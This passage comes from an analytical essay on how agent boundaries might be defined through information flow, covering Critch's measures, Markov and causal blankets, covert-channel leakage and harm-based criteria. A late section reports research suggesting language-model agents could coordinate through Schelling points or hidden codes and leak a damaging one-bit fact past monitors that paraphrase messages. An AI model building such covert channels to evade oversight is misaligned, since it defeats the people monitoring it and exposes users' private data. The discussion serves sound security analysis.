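A larger difference is that Critch's measures describe the information flow that occurs under a particular distribution of world histories, while confinement concerns what any program could send.

Suppose there is a side path from the viscera to the environment that carries one bit per step and flips it with probability 0.45. Its capacity is 1 − H(0.45), or about 0.007 bits per step. The exfiltration depends on what the interior bit does:

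- If the bit is a fresh coin toss at every step, exfiltration is about 0.007 bits per step, equal to the capacity.
- If the bit is always 0, exfiltration is zero, because there is nothing to learn.
- If a coin toss sets the bit once and it never changes, at most one bit can leak in total. An environment that remembers its readings learns less and less from each new one.

The path is the same in every case. Over 10,000 steps, a hostile program could use it to send up to about 72 bits, even if a previous program always kept the bit at 0.

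An observer who takes the majority of 10,000 readings of the single coin toss will almost certainly know the bit, even though exfiltration has averaged at most 0.0001 bits per step.

The owner of a computer can't ignore unused paths, although a biologist describing a particular cell may reasonably do so. The owner could adapt Critch's definition to confinement by replacing the actual flow with the highest flow that any behaviour of the viscera could produce.

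If exfiltration is exactly zero and every combination of V, A, P and E has some chance of occurring at each step, the capacity for direct flow across the boundary is also zero. The next state of the passive boundary and environment then has the same distribution whatever the viscera contain, so a different program could not send anything directly across the boundary either. An interior bit that is always 0 fails this condition, so an analyst testing for an open path has to vary the interior deliberately, as Ge and colleagues did with the senders they wrote for each processor component.

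### Combining the steps

Critch leaves open how to combine the information that crosses at different steps. The combining function, Agg, could be an ordinary average, a discounted average that gives later steps less weight, or the maximum. The choice can greatly change how serious a leak looks.

The table compares three leaks over 10,000 steps, in bits per step. In the discounted average, each step counts 1% less than the one before it.

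| Leak | Average | Discounted average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits at the first step, then nothing | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 bits at step 1,001, nothing at other steps | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 0.01 bits at every step | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All three leak 100 bits in total, so their averages are identical, although a sudden burst could give away most of an encryption key before anyone noticed. The maximum detects the bursts but makes the steady leak look harmless. Discounting gives little weight to a burst that comes late, so it would be a poor choice for protecting a secret that stays valuable.

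An owner who wants to protect a short secret would do better to limit both the total information flow over the period in which the secret matters and the maximum flow at any one step. Critch's framework allows this because it does not prescribe a particular aggregation function, Agg.

### Fine detail and fast signals

The measures also depend on how finely the model describes the world. Suppose the interior value is a real number, and at each step the environment adds a thousandth of its own value to it, with no noise. Someone who knows the interior value before and after can subtract one from the other and recover the environment's value to unlimited precision. The mutual information is therefore infinite, and would be even if the environment added only a millionth of its value.

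*The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) addresses this difficulty for related measures. An infinite result does not show which of two influences is larger, so the paper proposes making the variables discrete. Adding noise also solves the problem. If the environment's value and the noise are both normally distributed with the same spread, an influence with a coefficient of one thousandth carries only about 0.0000007 bits per step.

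The formulas can also err in the other direction, missing a perfect leak if the time steps are too long. Suppose a system tosses a fresh coin during each step to set its interior bit, and the environment copies the result before the step ends. The environment then always has a copy of the current interior bit. Critch suggests that later work could add a setting for the length of a step, but does not consider it crucial.

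Exfiltration is nevertheless zero. The formula measures how much the old interior bit reveals about the new state of the environment, and it reveals nothing because the environment has copied the new bit. Infiltration is also zero. Shorter steps would reveal the leak, since the toss and the copying would then happen in different steps.

### Causal blankets

Rosas and colleagues propose an alternative that derives the perceptions and actions from data. Their method starts with two processes, such as an agent and its environment, and works out what each needs to contribute to predictions of the other:

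1. Take all the possible past histories of the agent.
2. Put two histories in the same group if they always lead to the same predictions about the environment's next state, whatever the environment's own past has been.
3. Call the current group the agent's active variable. It keeps every difference in the agent's past that affects what the environment does next, and discards the rest.
4. Do the same for the environment's histories to find the sensory variable.

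The two variables together form the causal blanket. Suppose the tax program's only outside effect is that it runs longer for incomes above 50,000. Those incomes then fall into one group and all other incomes into another, so the active variable is a single bit.

Rosas and colleagues proved that every pair of processes has exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in labelling. Unlike the Markov blankets in Friston's theory, a causal blanket does not require the system to have settled into a steady state. The processes need not be Markov chains either.

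Because a causal blanket always exists, finding one does not show that the agent has a well-sealed boundary. The method treats the program's running time as part of its action, even if nobody intended it to carry information. The method can therefore help find a covert channel, but the analyst needs a separate list of permitted outputs to classify that channel as a leak. It also works only with what the analyst has measured, so if an unmeasured third process drives both the agent and the environment, the active variable may predict the environment without affecting it.

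The framework does include a term that detects the fast copying in the coin example. Rosas and colleagues measure how much information the next states of the two processes share, given both their pasts. In the coin example, this is one bit per step. They note that this shared information may come from sampling too rarely, as it does here, or from a real interaction that belongs to the two processes jointly. When it is large, they consider the division into perception and action a poor description of the system, even though a causal blanket still exists.

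### Can a blanket follow a moving agent?

Causal blankets and Critch's measures both need someone to say which part of the world is the agent, which is difficult if the agent moves. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, argued in 2023 that for this reason Markov blankets can't represent agent boundaries, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

Suppose a model of the world has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a grasshopper is about to jump left or right. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables in the model. A blanket around the landing spot on the left will contain no grasshopper if the grasshopper jumps right, and a blanket around both landing spots will always contain a patch of grass as well as the grasshopper.

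Finding out which way the grasshopper jumped does not help, because the blanket describes the probabilities in the model before anyone knows the outcome. Demski saw one possible solution, which was to add a variable that stands for the grasshopper wherever it goes. But anyone who built that model would already have identified the agent and would not need the blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, who also writes about Markov blankets, replied that the argument applies only to what he called structural blankets, which consist of variables the model already contains. The general definition requires only statistical independence, so a blanket can use new variables calculated from the old ones. For example, the temperature of the grasshopper's outer surface is a definite quantity wherever the grasshopper lands, although the calculation has to use different regions of space each time.

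Critch's definition seems to allow this, since V, A, P and E are functions of the whole state of the world and need not correspond to fixed places. The four parts must account for everything, so one of them would still have to include the grasshopper's location. It could be the environment, which the grasshopper changes by jumping.

Demski accepted Wentworth's point and for a time marked the post as no longer endorsed. The title has since changed again. Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, an index of posts on the subject, lists it with the qualification "Unless they're non-causal; see comments." The objection therefore still applies to blankets made from a fixed set of variables in a causal model of physics, but not to Markov blankets in general.

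The reply creates a problem for Critch's distinction between inputs and outputs, which relies on a causal model whose arrows show which variables influence which. Demski pointed out that newly calculated variables may not fit into such a model, so the distinction could be lost. Another commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, in which changing a variable such as the grasshopper's position would correspond to a definite physical change, but nobody in the discussion worked this out in detail. Still, according to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Chipmonk's summary of Demski's earlier position, Demski saw no fundamental reason why a suitable mathematical structure could not exist.

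Living things raise a related problem even when they stay in one place, because they constantly replace the material they are made of. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that organisms don't have stable Markov blankets, since they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. Beck and Ramstead respond to such objections by letting the blanket move. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system as inside, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time. An element can't go from inside to environment without first being part of the boundary. In a burning fuse, for example, the boundary of the flame is the point between the burned and unburned parts, which moves along the fuse.

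Allowing blankets to move greatly increases the number of candidates. Beck and Ramstead note that every element has a Markov blanket at every moment, so having one is not enough to make something an object. They therefore also apply Occam's razor, looking for the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. In simple numerical experiments, their algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of swinging balls.

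## What imperfect isolation implies for an agent boundary

A boundary that moves with an agent still has to separate the agent from its surroundings, and real boundaries do this imperfectly. People give off heat, viruses get into cells, and computers reveal what they are doing through the electricity they draw. A sceptic could argue from this that agents have no boundaries at all:

1. An agent has a boundary only if no information crosses between its inside and its outside except through its declared inputs and outputs.
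2. Every physical system exchanges some information with its surroundings in other ways.
3. Therefore, no physical agent has a boundary.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The second premise is stronger than the claim that everything is physically coupled to its surroundings, because a coupling may carry no readable message. But the premise is hard to deny for a warm body or a working computer with an observer nearby. Most replies therefore accept it and replace the first premise with a weaker condition. The exception is the view that information flow exists only relative to a model, which challenges the second premise.

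### Allowing a small flow

The simplest way to weaken the first premise is to let a little information cross the boundary outside the declared inputs and outputs. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch requires a boundary to separate inside from outside only approximately. Demski remarked in the discussion of *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that Critch's construction is therefore not strictly a Markov blanket. Everyday words allow similar imperfection, as when we call a coat waterproof even if a few molecules of water get through.

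Deciding how much flow to allow is difficult. Suppose biologists agreed on a limit of 0.01 bits per step. A leak of 0.001 bits per step would be only a tenth of the limit, but it could pass 1,000 bits in a million steps. At one millisecond per step, a computer with this leak could reveal seven 128-bit encryption keys in about 17 minutes.

A lower limit on the leak rate would only delay the problem, because a steady leak will exceed any total if the agent runs long enough. The limit therefore has to apply to the total leaked over a stated period. For example, keeping the total below the four bits of the woman's income bracket over a million steps requires an average below 0.000004 bits per step.

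The owner of a computer can set such a limit because she knows what she wants to protect and for how long, as with the small message criterion. Nobody has that kind of knowledge to set a limit for a bacterium. If one biologist allows 0.01 bits per step and another allows 0.001, they may disagree about which organisms have boundaries, and measuring the organisms more carefully would not show who is right.

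This is a problem for anyone who wants an exact definition, but it does not prove the sceptic right. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Boundaries can also form and disappear gradually. A commenter on Critch's post gave the examples of a baby, who becomes separate from its mother over time, and a dying person, who may lose agency over years. One response is to measure how separate a system is without setting a threshold for having a boundary.

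### Possati's measure of separation

Possati proposed a graded measure of this kind in 2025. With V for the inside, E for the environment and B for the boundary, as in Critch's definition, it is

S = 1 − I(V;E|B) / I(V;E).

The denominator is the information that the inside and the environment share. The numerator is the information they still share given the state of the boundary. If S is 1, the boundary accounts for the whole connection between them. If S is 0, knowing the boundary's state does not change how much information they share.

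Possati calculates this value at every point in a space and calls the result the Markov blanket density. Everything within one radius of the point counts as inside, everything between that radius and a larger one counts as boundary, and the rest is environment. The modeller chooses both radii (0.1 and 0.2 in the simulations), so the method replaces the choice of a threshold with a choice of scale. Possati accepts that the density is relative to an observer and a scale, and takes no position on whether it is a real property of physical space.

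Because the measure is a ratio, a high value does not guarantee a small leak. Suppose a system shares a million bits with its environment, and its boundary accounts for all but 1,000 of them. Its score is 0.999. A system that shares only two bits, one of which its boundary accounts for, scores 0.5, although only one bit bypasses its boundary instead of 1,000.

The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the inside and the environment are each set by a separate coin toss, and the boundary shows only whether the two results match. The inside and the environment share no information, but anyone who knows the boundary can work out one from the other. The numerator is then one bit and the denominator is zero. Possati adds a millionth to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives a value of about minus one million. Possati then raises any value below 0.001 to 0.001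 and lowers any value above 0.999 to 0.999, so the procedure never reports a perfect boundary.

Possati's interpretation of the scale has a further problem. In the model, an agent moves so as to reduce its free energy, roughly the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses. Its speed is proportional to 1 − S, so it stops moving where S is 1. Possati takes this value to mean that the agent can learn nothing about its environment. But S is also 1 for a boiler that responds to the weather only through a thermometer, because the thermometer accounts for the whole connection between them. An S of 1 shows that nothing bypasses the boundary, but a lot of information may still pass through it.

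### Looking for the weakest connection

Another way to avoid a fixed threshold is to say that a boundary lies wherever the flow across it is weak compared with the flow inside. This also means rejecting the first premise, since a cell could leak constantly and still have a boundary if its parts affected one another much more than the outside affected them.

Friston used a related method in a 2013 simulation, which *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* describes. The simulation contained particles moving through a thick fluid and affecting one another at short range. Friston took these steps:

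1. He recorded which particles had an electrochemical effect on which others.
2. He found the eight most densely connected elements and called them internal.
3. He traced which other elements affected the internal ones directly, which ones the internal ones affected, and what else affected those.
4. He called these elements the Markov blanket and everything else external.

On a plot, the blanket surrounded the internal particles rather like a cell membrane. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* points out that this was not surprising, because the particles were close together and interacted mostly at short range. Friston's choices also affected the result. He decided how many elements counted as internal and ignored the ordinary mechanical forces between the particles, although the simulation included them.

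Even if everyone agreed on which forces to count, several boundaries might qualify. Suppose an office has two computers. The two programs on each computer exchange 1,000 bits a second, the computers exchange 10 bits a second with each other, and the office exchanges 0.1 bits a second with the rest of the world. The flow between the computers is 1% of the flow inside each one, and the flow between the office and the world is 1% of the flow between the computers. By this comparison, each computer has as good a boundary as the whole office.

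The answer can depend on the method of comparison. If we divide the flow across a boundary by the total flow inside it, the office scores far better than either computer, with a ratio of about 0.00005 compared with 0.01. But this method favours large systems, and the universe would score best because nothing lies outside it.

In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that the Markov property does not pick out a unique or stationary boundary in biological agents. Another philosopher, Jakob Hohwy, had argued that Markov blankets conflict with the view that the mind extends into the body and the surrounding world. Clark replies that the existence of many changeable boundaries supports that view.

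Nested boundaries do not support the sceptic's case either, because an agent with several boundaries still has a boundary. A liver cell can have a boundary, and so can the liver and the person that contain it. But anyone who asks whether information has leaked has to say which boundary they mean, because a hormone that passes from one of the person's cells to another leaves the first cell without leaving the person.

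*Understanding Agency Through Markov Blankets* notes that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries but is not sensibly described as an agent. A weak connection to the outside may show where an object ends, but it is not enough to show that the object is an agent.

### Boundaries as features of a model

Mutual information is defined between variables that somebody has to choose. Suppose the tax program takes either 10.000 or 10.001 seconds, depending on the woman's income. A model that records the time in milliseconds contains a leak of up to one bit per run, but one that rounds it to the nearest second contains none. On this view, the sceptic's second premise, which treats information flow as a plain physical fact, is neither true nor false until someone specifies a model, and it is false in some models. The proof that information cannot flow between partitions in seL4, for example, establishes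 zero flow relative to a model.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* gives reasons to think that Markov blankets are relative in this way. It distinguishes a "Pearl blanket", a statistical tool that is part of a model, from a "Friston blanket", a supposed physical boundary in the system being modelled.

To find a Pearl blanket, someone must first decide what is inside it. In a network of variables, the blanket around a chosen variable consists of the variables that directly affect it, the variables it directly affects, and any other variables that directly affect the ones it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a network of 20 variables, choosing the tenth hidden variable as the inside gives a blanket of six variables, while choosing the ninth gives a different blanket. The calculation cannot determine which of the two is the agent.

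The paper's other example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the patient's spine make the leg kick, and either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make them fire. Suppose a modeller treats the brain's command as the inside. The neurons belong to its blanket, the boundary around it, because the command affects them. The hammer also belongs to the blanket, even though it is outside the patient's body, because it affects the same neurons. Someone who sees that the neurons fired needs to know whether the hammer struck to judge whether the brain sent a command.

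Treating the spinal neurons as the inside does not solve the problem, because the kick then belongs to the blanket, and so does anything else that could move the leg, such as another person kicking it. The contents of the blanket also depend on how detailed the model is. If the modeller adds the tendon that the hammer strikes, the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket around the brain's command.

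The paper concludes that Friston's followers face a dilemma. They can use blankets as statistical tools, which is uncontroversial but doesn't show where agents end. Or they can treat blankets as real boundaries, but that claim rests mostly on further assumptions about the world.

The paper drew more than 30 commentaries, and Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues replied to them in *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022). Some commentators thought the paper had drawn the line between map and territory too sharply. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) proposes a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. *Markov blankets as boundary conditions* (2022) argues that whether blankets are real depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment, and that answering this requires a realist view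 of science.

Defining boundaries relative to a model is a problem for someone guarding a secret, because she can get a boundary just by leaving a leak out of her model. The woman could do this by rounding the running time, but the leak would remain because the company could still measure milliseconds.

The reply is more convincing if the model has to include everything that a particular observer can measure. Whether the tax program leaks to that observer is then a factual question, although the answer may differ for an observer with a better clock. A computer's owner can consider which attackers she is worried about, but it is less obvious which observer should count for a cell. If the observer could measure everything, the second premise would be as plausible as before.

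### Whether the decision process survives

Critch's definition suggests a different test: whether the boundary and viscera make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going, including their ability to make those decisions. Under this test, an agent can survive information bypassing its boundary, as long as this does not destroy its decision process. The test replaces the first premise with a condition about survival, and it also excludes the rock, which does nothing to preserve itself.

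The DNA exchange between Alex and Bailey shows how the test differs from counting bits. Critch does not count the exchange as a violation of Bailey's boundary, because Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep working and that rule leads Bailey to open up. If Alex had forced its DNA through a closed membrane, the same number of bits could have crossed without involving Bailey's decision rule.

Critch compares this with respect for human autonomy. He cites the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, which requires researchers to respect people's ability to decide for themselves. He also speculates that groups of living things tend to develop rules for respecting one another's boundaries. Information flow and causation are easier to agree on than a particular organism's preferences, so they could provide a common standard. Critch suspects that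 someone could prove a theorem about this, but does not offer one.

Critch's mathematics does not fully support his judgement about Alex and Bailey. He calls a decision rule a good fit if its total error over a period is small, which again raises the question of how small the error must be. A rule's error also cannot be lower than the infiltration, and a welcome exchange of DNA counts as infiltration just as an attack does. If 1,000 bits of DNA enter Bailey in a single step and the formula takes the maximum over all steps, the result would suggest that Bailey's boundary had failed.

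If the opening in Bailey's membrane counts as part of its passive boundary, the DNA arrives through a proper input and causes no infiltration. But a hole made by an attacker could count as part of the boundary too. To distinguish the two cases, the formulas would need a further condition on how the opening came about.

Consent is also hard to define in terms of decision rules. Suppose Bailey opens up to any organism with a certain chemical on its surface, and a parasite carries that chemical. Letting the parasite in follows Bailey's rule. If the parasite destroys Bailey, the test correctly detects that the decision process did not survive. But if the parasite only takes some of Bailey's food and leaves the rule intact, the test detects nothing wrong. Human consent usually requires that the person was not deceived, but a rule that only predicts behaviour does not include this requirement.

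The survival test is weakest when the harm is disclosure. If the tax program leaks the woman's income, both she and the program can go on making decisions exactly as before. An eavesdropper who copies an encryption key does not change the computer that holds it. Survival may therefore be a reasonable test for an organism's boundary, but it cannot replace confinement.

### Measuring harm instead of bits

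Another reply is to reject the first premise and argue that a boundary exists to prevent harm. On this view, information may cross outside the declared inputs and outputs as long as it cannot cause unacceptable damage. This would explain why a person can ignore the heat their skin gives off but not a leaked bank password.

Schroeder de Witt argues that limits on information do not automatically limit harm. He starts from Lampson's example of the bill, but supposes the customer can no longer write it herself because the code that calculates it belongs to a complicated old program she cannot inspect or replace. She can check only that the total looks roughly right. She can still calculate a limit on the leak by multiplying the channel's capacity per message by the number of messages.

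He then supposes that the service and its owner are strategic, which means that they can reason about what to send and how to interpret it. They also share background knowledge, so certain choices stand out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people use such choices, now known as Schelling points, to coordinate without communicating. The leak could then work as follows:

1. The service looks for a fact about the customer that would be especially damaging and takes only a few bits to express.
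2. The owner works out which fact the service would choose, without receiving a message about it.
3. The service uses the bill to send only the answer.

Suppose the woman has applied to the software company for a loan, and the most damaging fact is whether she is likely to default. The tax program could make the last digit of the bill odd for yes and even for no. This would reveal only one bit of a tax record containing millions, but it could lead the company to refuse her the loan. Reducing the channel from 100 bits to one would not reduce this harm.

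Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that this resembles data compression, where a shared codebook lets a sender use fewer bits, but he is concerned with which information the parties choose to keep. He also acknowledges that earlier research on quantitative information flow had measured leaks by how much they benefit an attacker, and had considered attackers who adapt. In those models, the analyst specifies in advance what the attacker values, whereas Schroeder de Witt considers parties who find the most damaging fact for themselves.

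A limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm, he says, only if the defender can also establish at least one of three conditions:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could send.

The last condition is often easy to meet if the harm requires leaking a large amount of data. A channel that can carry only 100 bits in total cannot reveal a million-bit photograph. The condition is much harder to meet for a yes-or-no fact, whose entropy is at most one bit. If the fact is true of one person in a hundred, its entropy is only about 0.08 bits.

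Most of the harm can remain even when the channel's capacity is below the entropy of the fact. Suppose the company initially thinks the woman is equally likely to default or not, so the fact has an entropy of one bit. If the program sends the answer once through a channel that flips it 11% of the time, the channel's capacity is only half a bit, but the company will still guess correctly 89% of the time. To keep the company's guesses to at most 51% correct, the woman would have to limit the total leak to about 0.0003 bits. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that limiting harm requires the channel to carry almost no information about the fact.

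The first condition is also less reassuring than it sounds, because even a simple program with no ability to reason could leak the most damaging fact in a record. Schroeder de Witt says that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to any other part of the record. But in Lampson's problem, a hostile owner may have written the program and chosen the fact in advance. Strategic parties can also choose a fact after seeing the data, without having agreed on it beforehand.

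Schroeder de Witt thinks that systems of AI agents built on language models are likely to have this problem. Nobody can fully specify how such agents will behave, and capable ones may be able to construct channels that are very hard to detect. He cites experiments in which language models coordinated without communicating or used simple hidden codes, although some of this evidence is preliminary. He also notes that no known method for hiding messages has a general guarantee against a monitor who deliberately alters them. Such a monitor could paraphrase every message, but this can make the agents less useful and may not remove a signal carried by the meaning.

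### From secrets to agent boundaries

Schroeder de Witt's argument is about confidential data, so it applies most directly to information that leaves an agent. His scenario requires a sender inside the boundary to work with someone outside it. A confined program may be such a sender, but a healthy person's body does not work with outsiders to reveal their secrets, so the condition that the sender is not strategic usually holds for people.

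That does not make a small leak harmless. Suppose a poker player's hands tremble involuntarily when she has good cards, and her opponent can watch for this just before deciding whether to bet. The leak may be only one bit per round, but that bit could decide the game. The opponent can also raise the stakes to provoke a reaction, which gives him some control over when the signal appears. A strategic receiver can therefore concentrate a leak on a valuable fact even if the sender is not strategic. This is consistent with Schroeder de Witt's argument, because his conditions are necessary for a conclusion about harm, and he does not claim that any one of them is always sufficient.

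A small amount of information entering an agent can also do disproportionate harm. In the example of the accounts program that prints an unauthorised cheque, the hidden code may need only a single bit from outside. The code already contains the name, the amount and the instructions for printing, so the person outside only has to signal when to print.

A single bit is much less useful to an attacker if nothing inside the agent is prepared to respond to it. An attacker who wanted to make an honest accounts program print a particular cheque would usually have to send the cheque's details too. But a small change can sometimes have a large effect even on an honest agent. If a flipped bit in a computer's memory changes a payment from "refused" to "approved", the program may complete the payment without any accomplice inside. The effect of a bit depends on how the agent is organised internally,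 which a measure of infiltration does not show.

The gap between information and harm therefore exists in both directions, but the coordination argument applies only if something inside is cooperating with someone outside. For the woman's tax record, harm means that the company learns something it can use against her, while for Bailey it might mean losing food, losing the ability to decide or dying. Someone has to choose which of these count before measuring harm, just as someone has to choose a threshold before calling a flow small.

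Harm to an agent cannot show where its boundary lies. Hail that destroys a farmer's crops harms him, but his field is not part of him in the way his brain is. An observer must know where the farmer's boundary lies before deciding whether information has crossed it. A limit on harm can help an owner decide which leaks to close, but only after something other than harm has identified what is inside the boundary.
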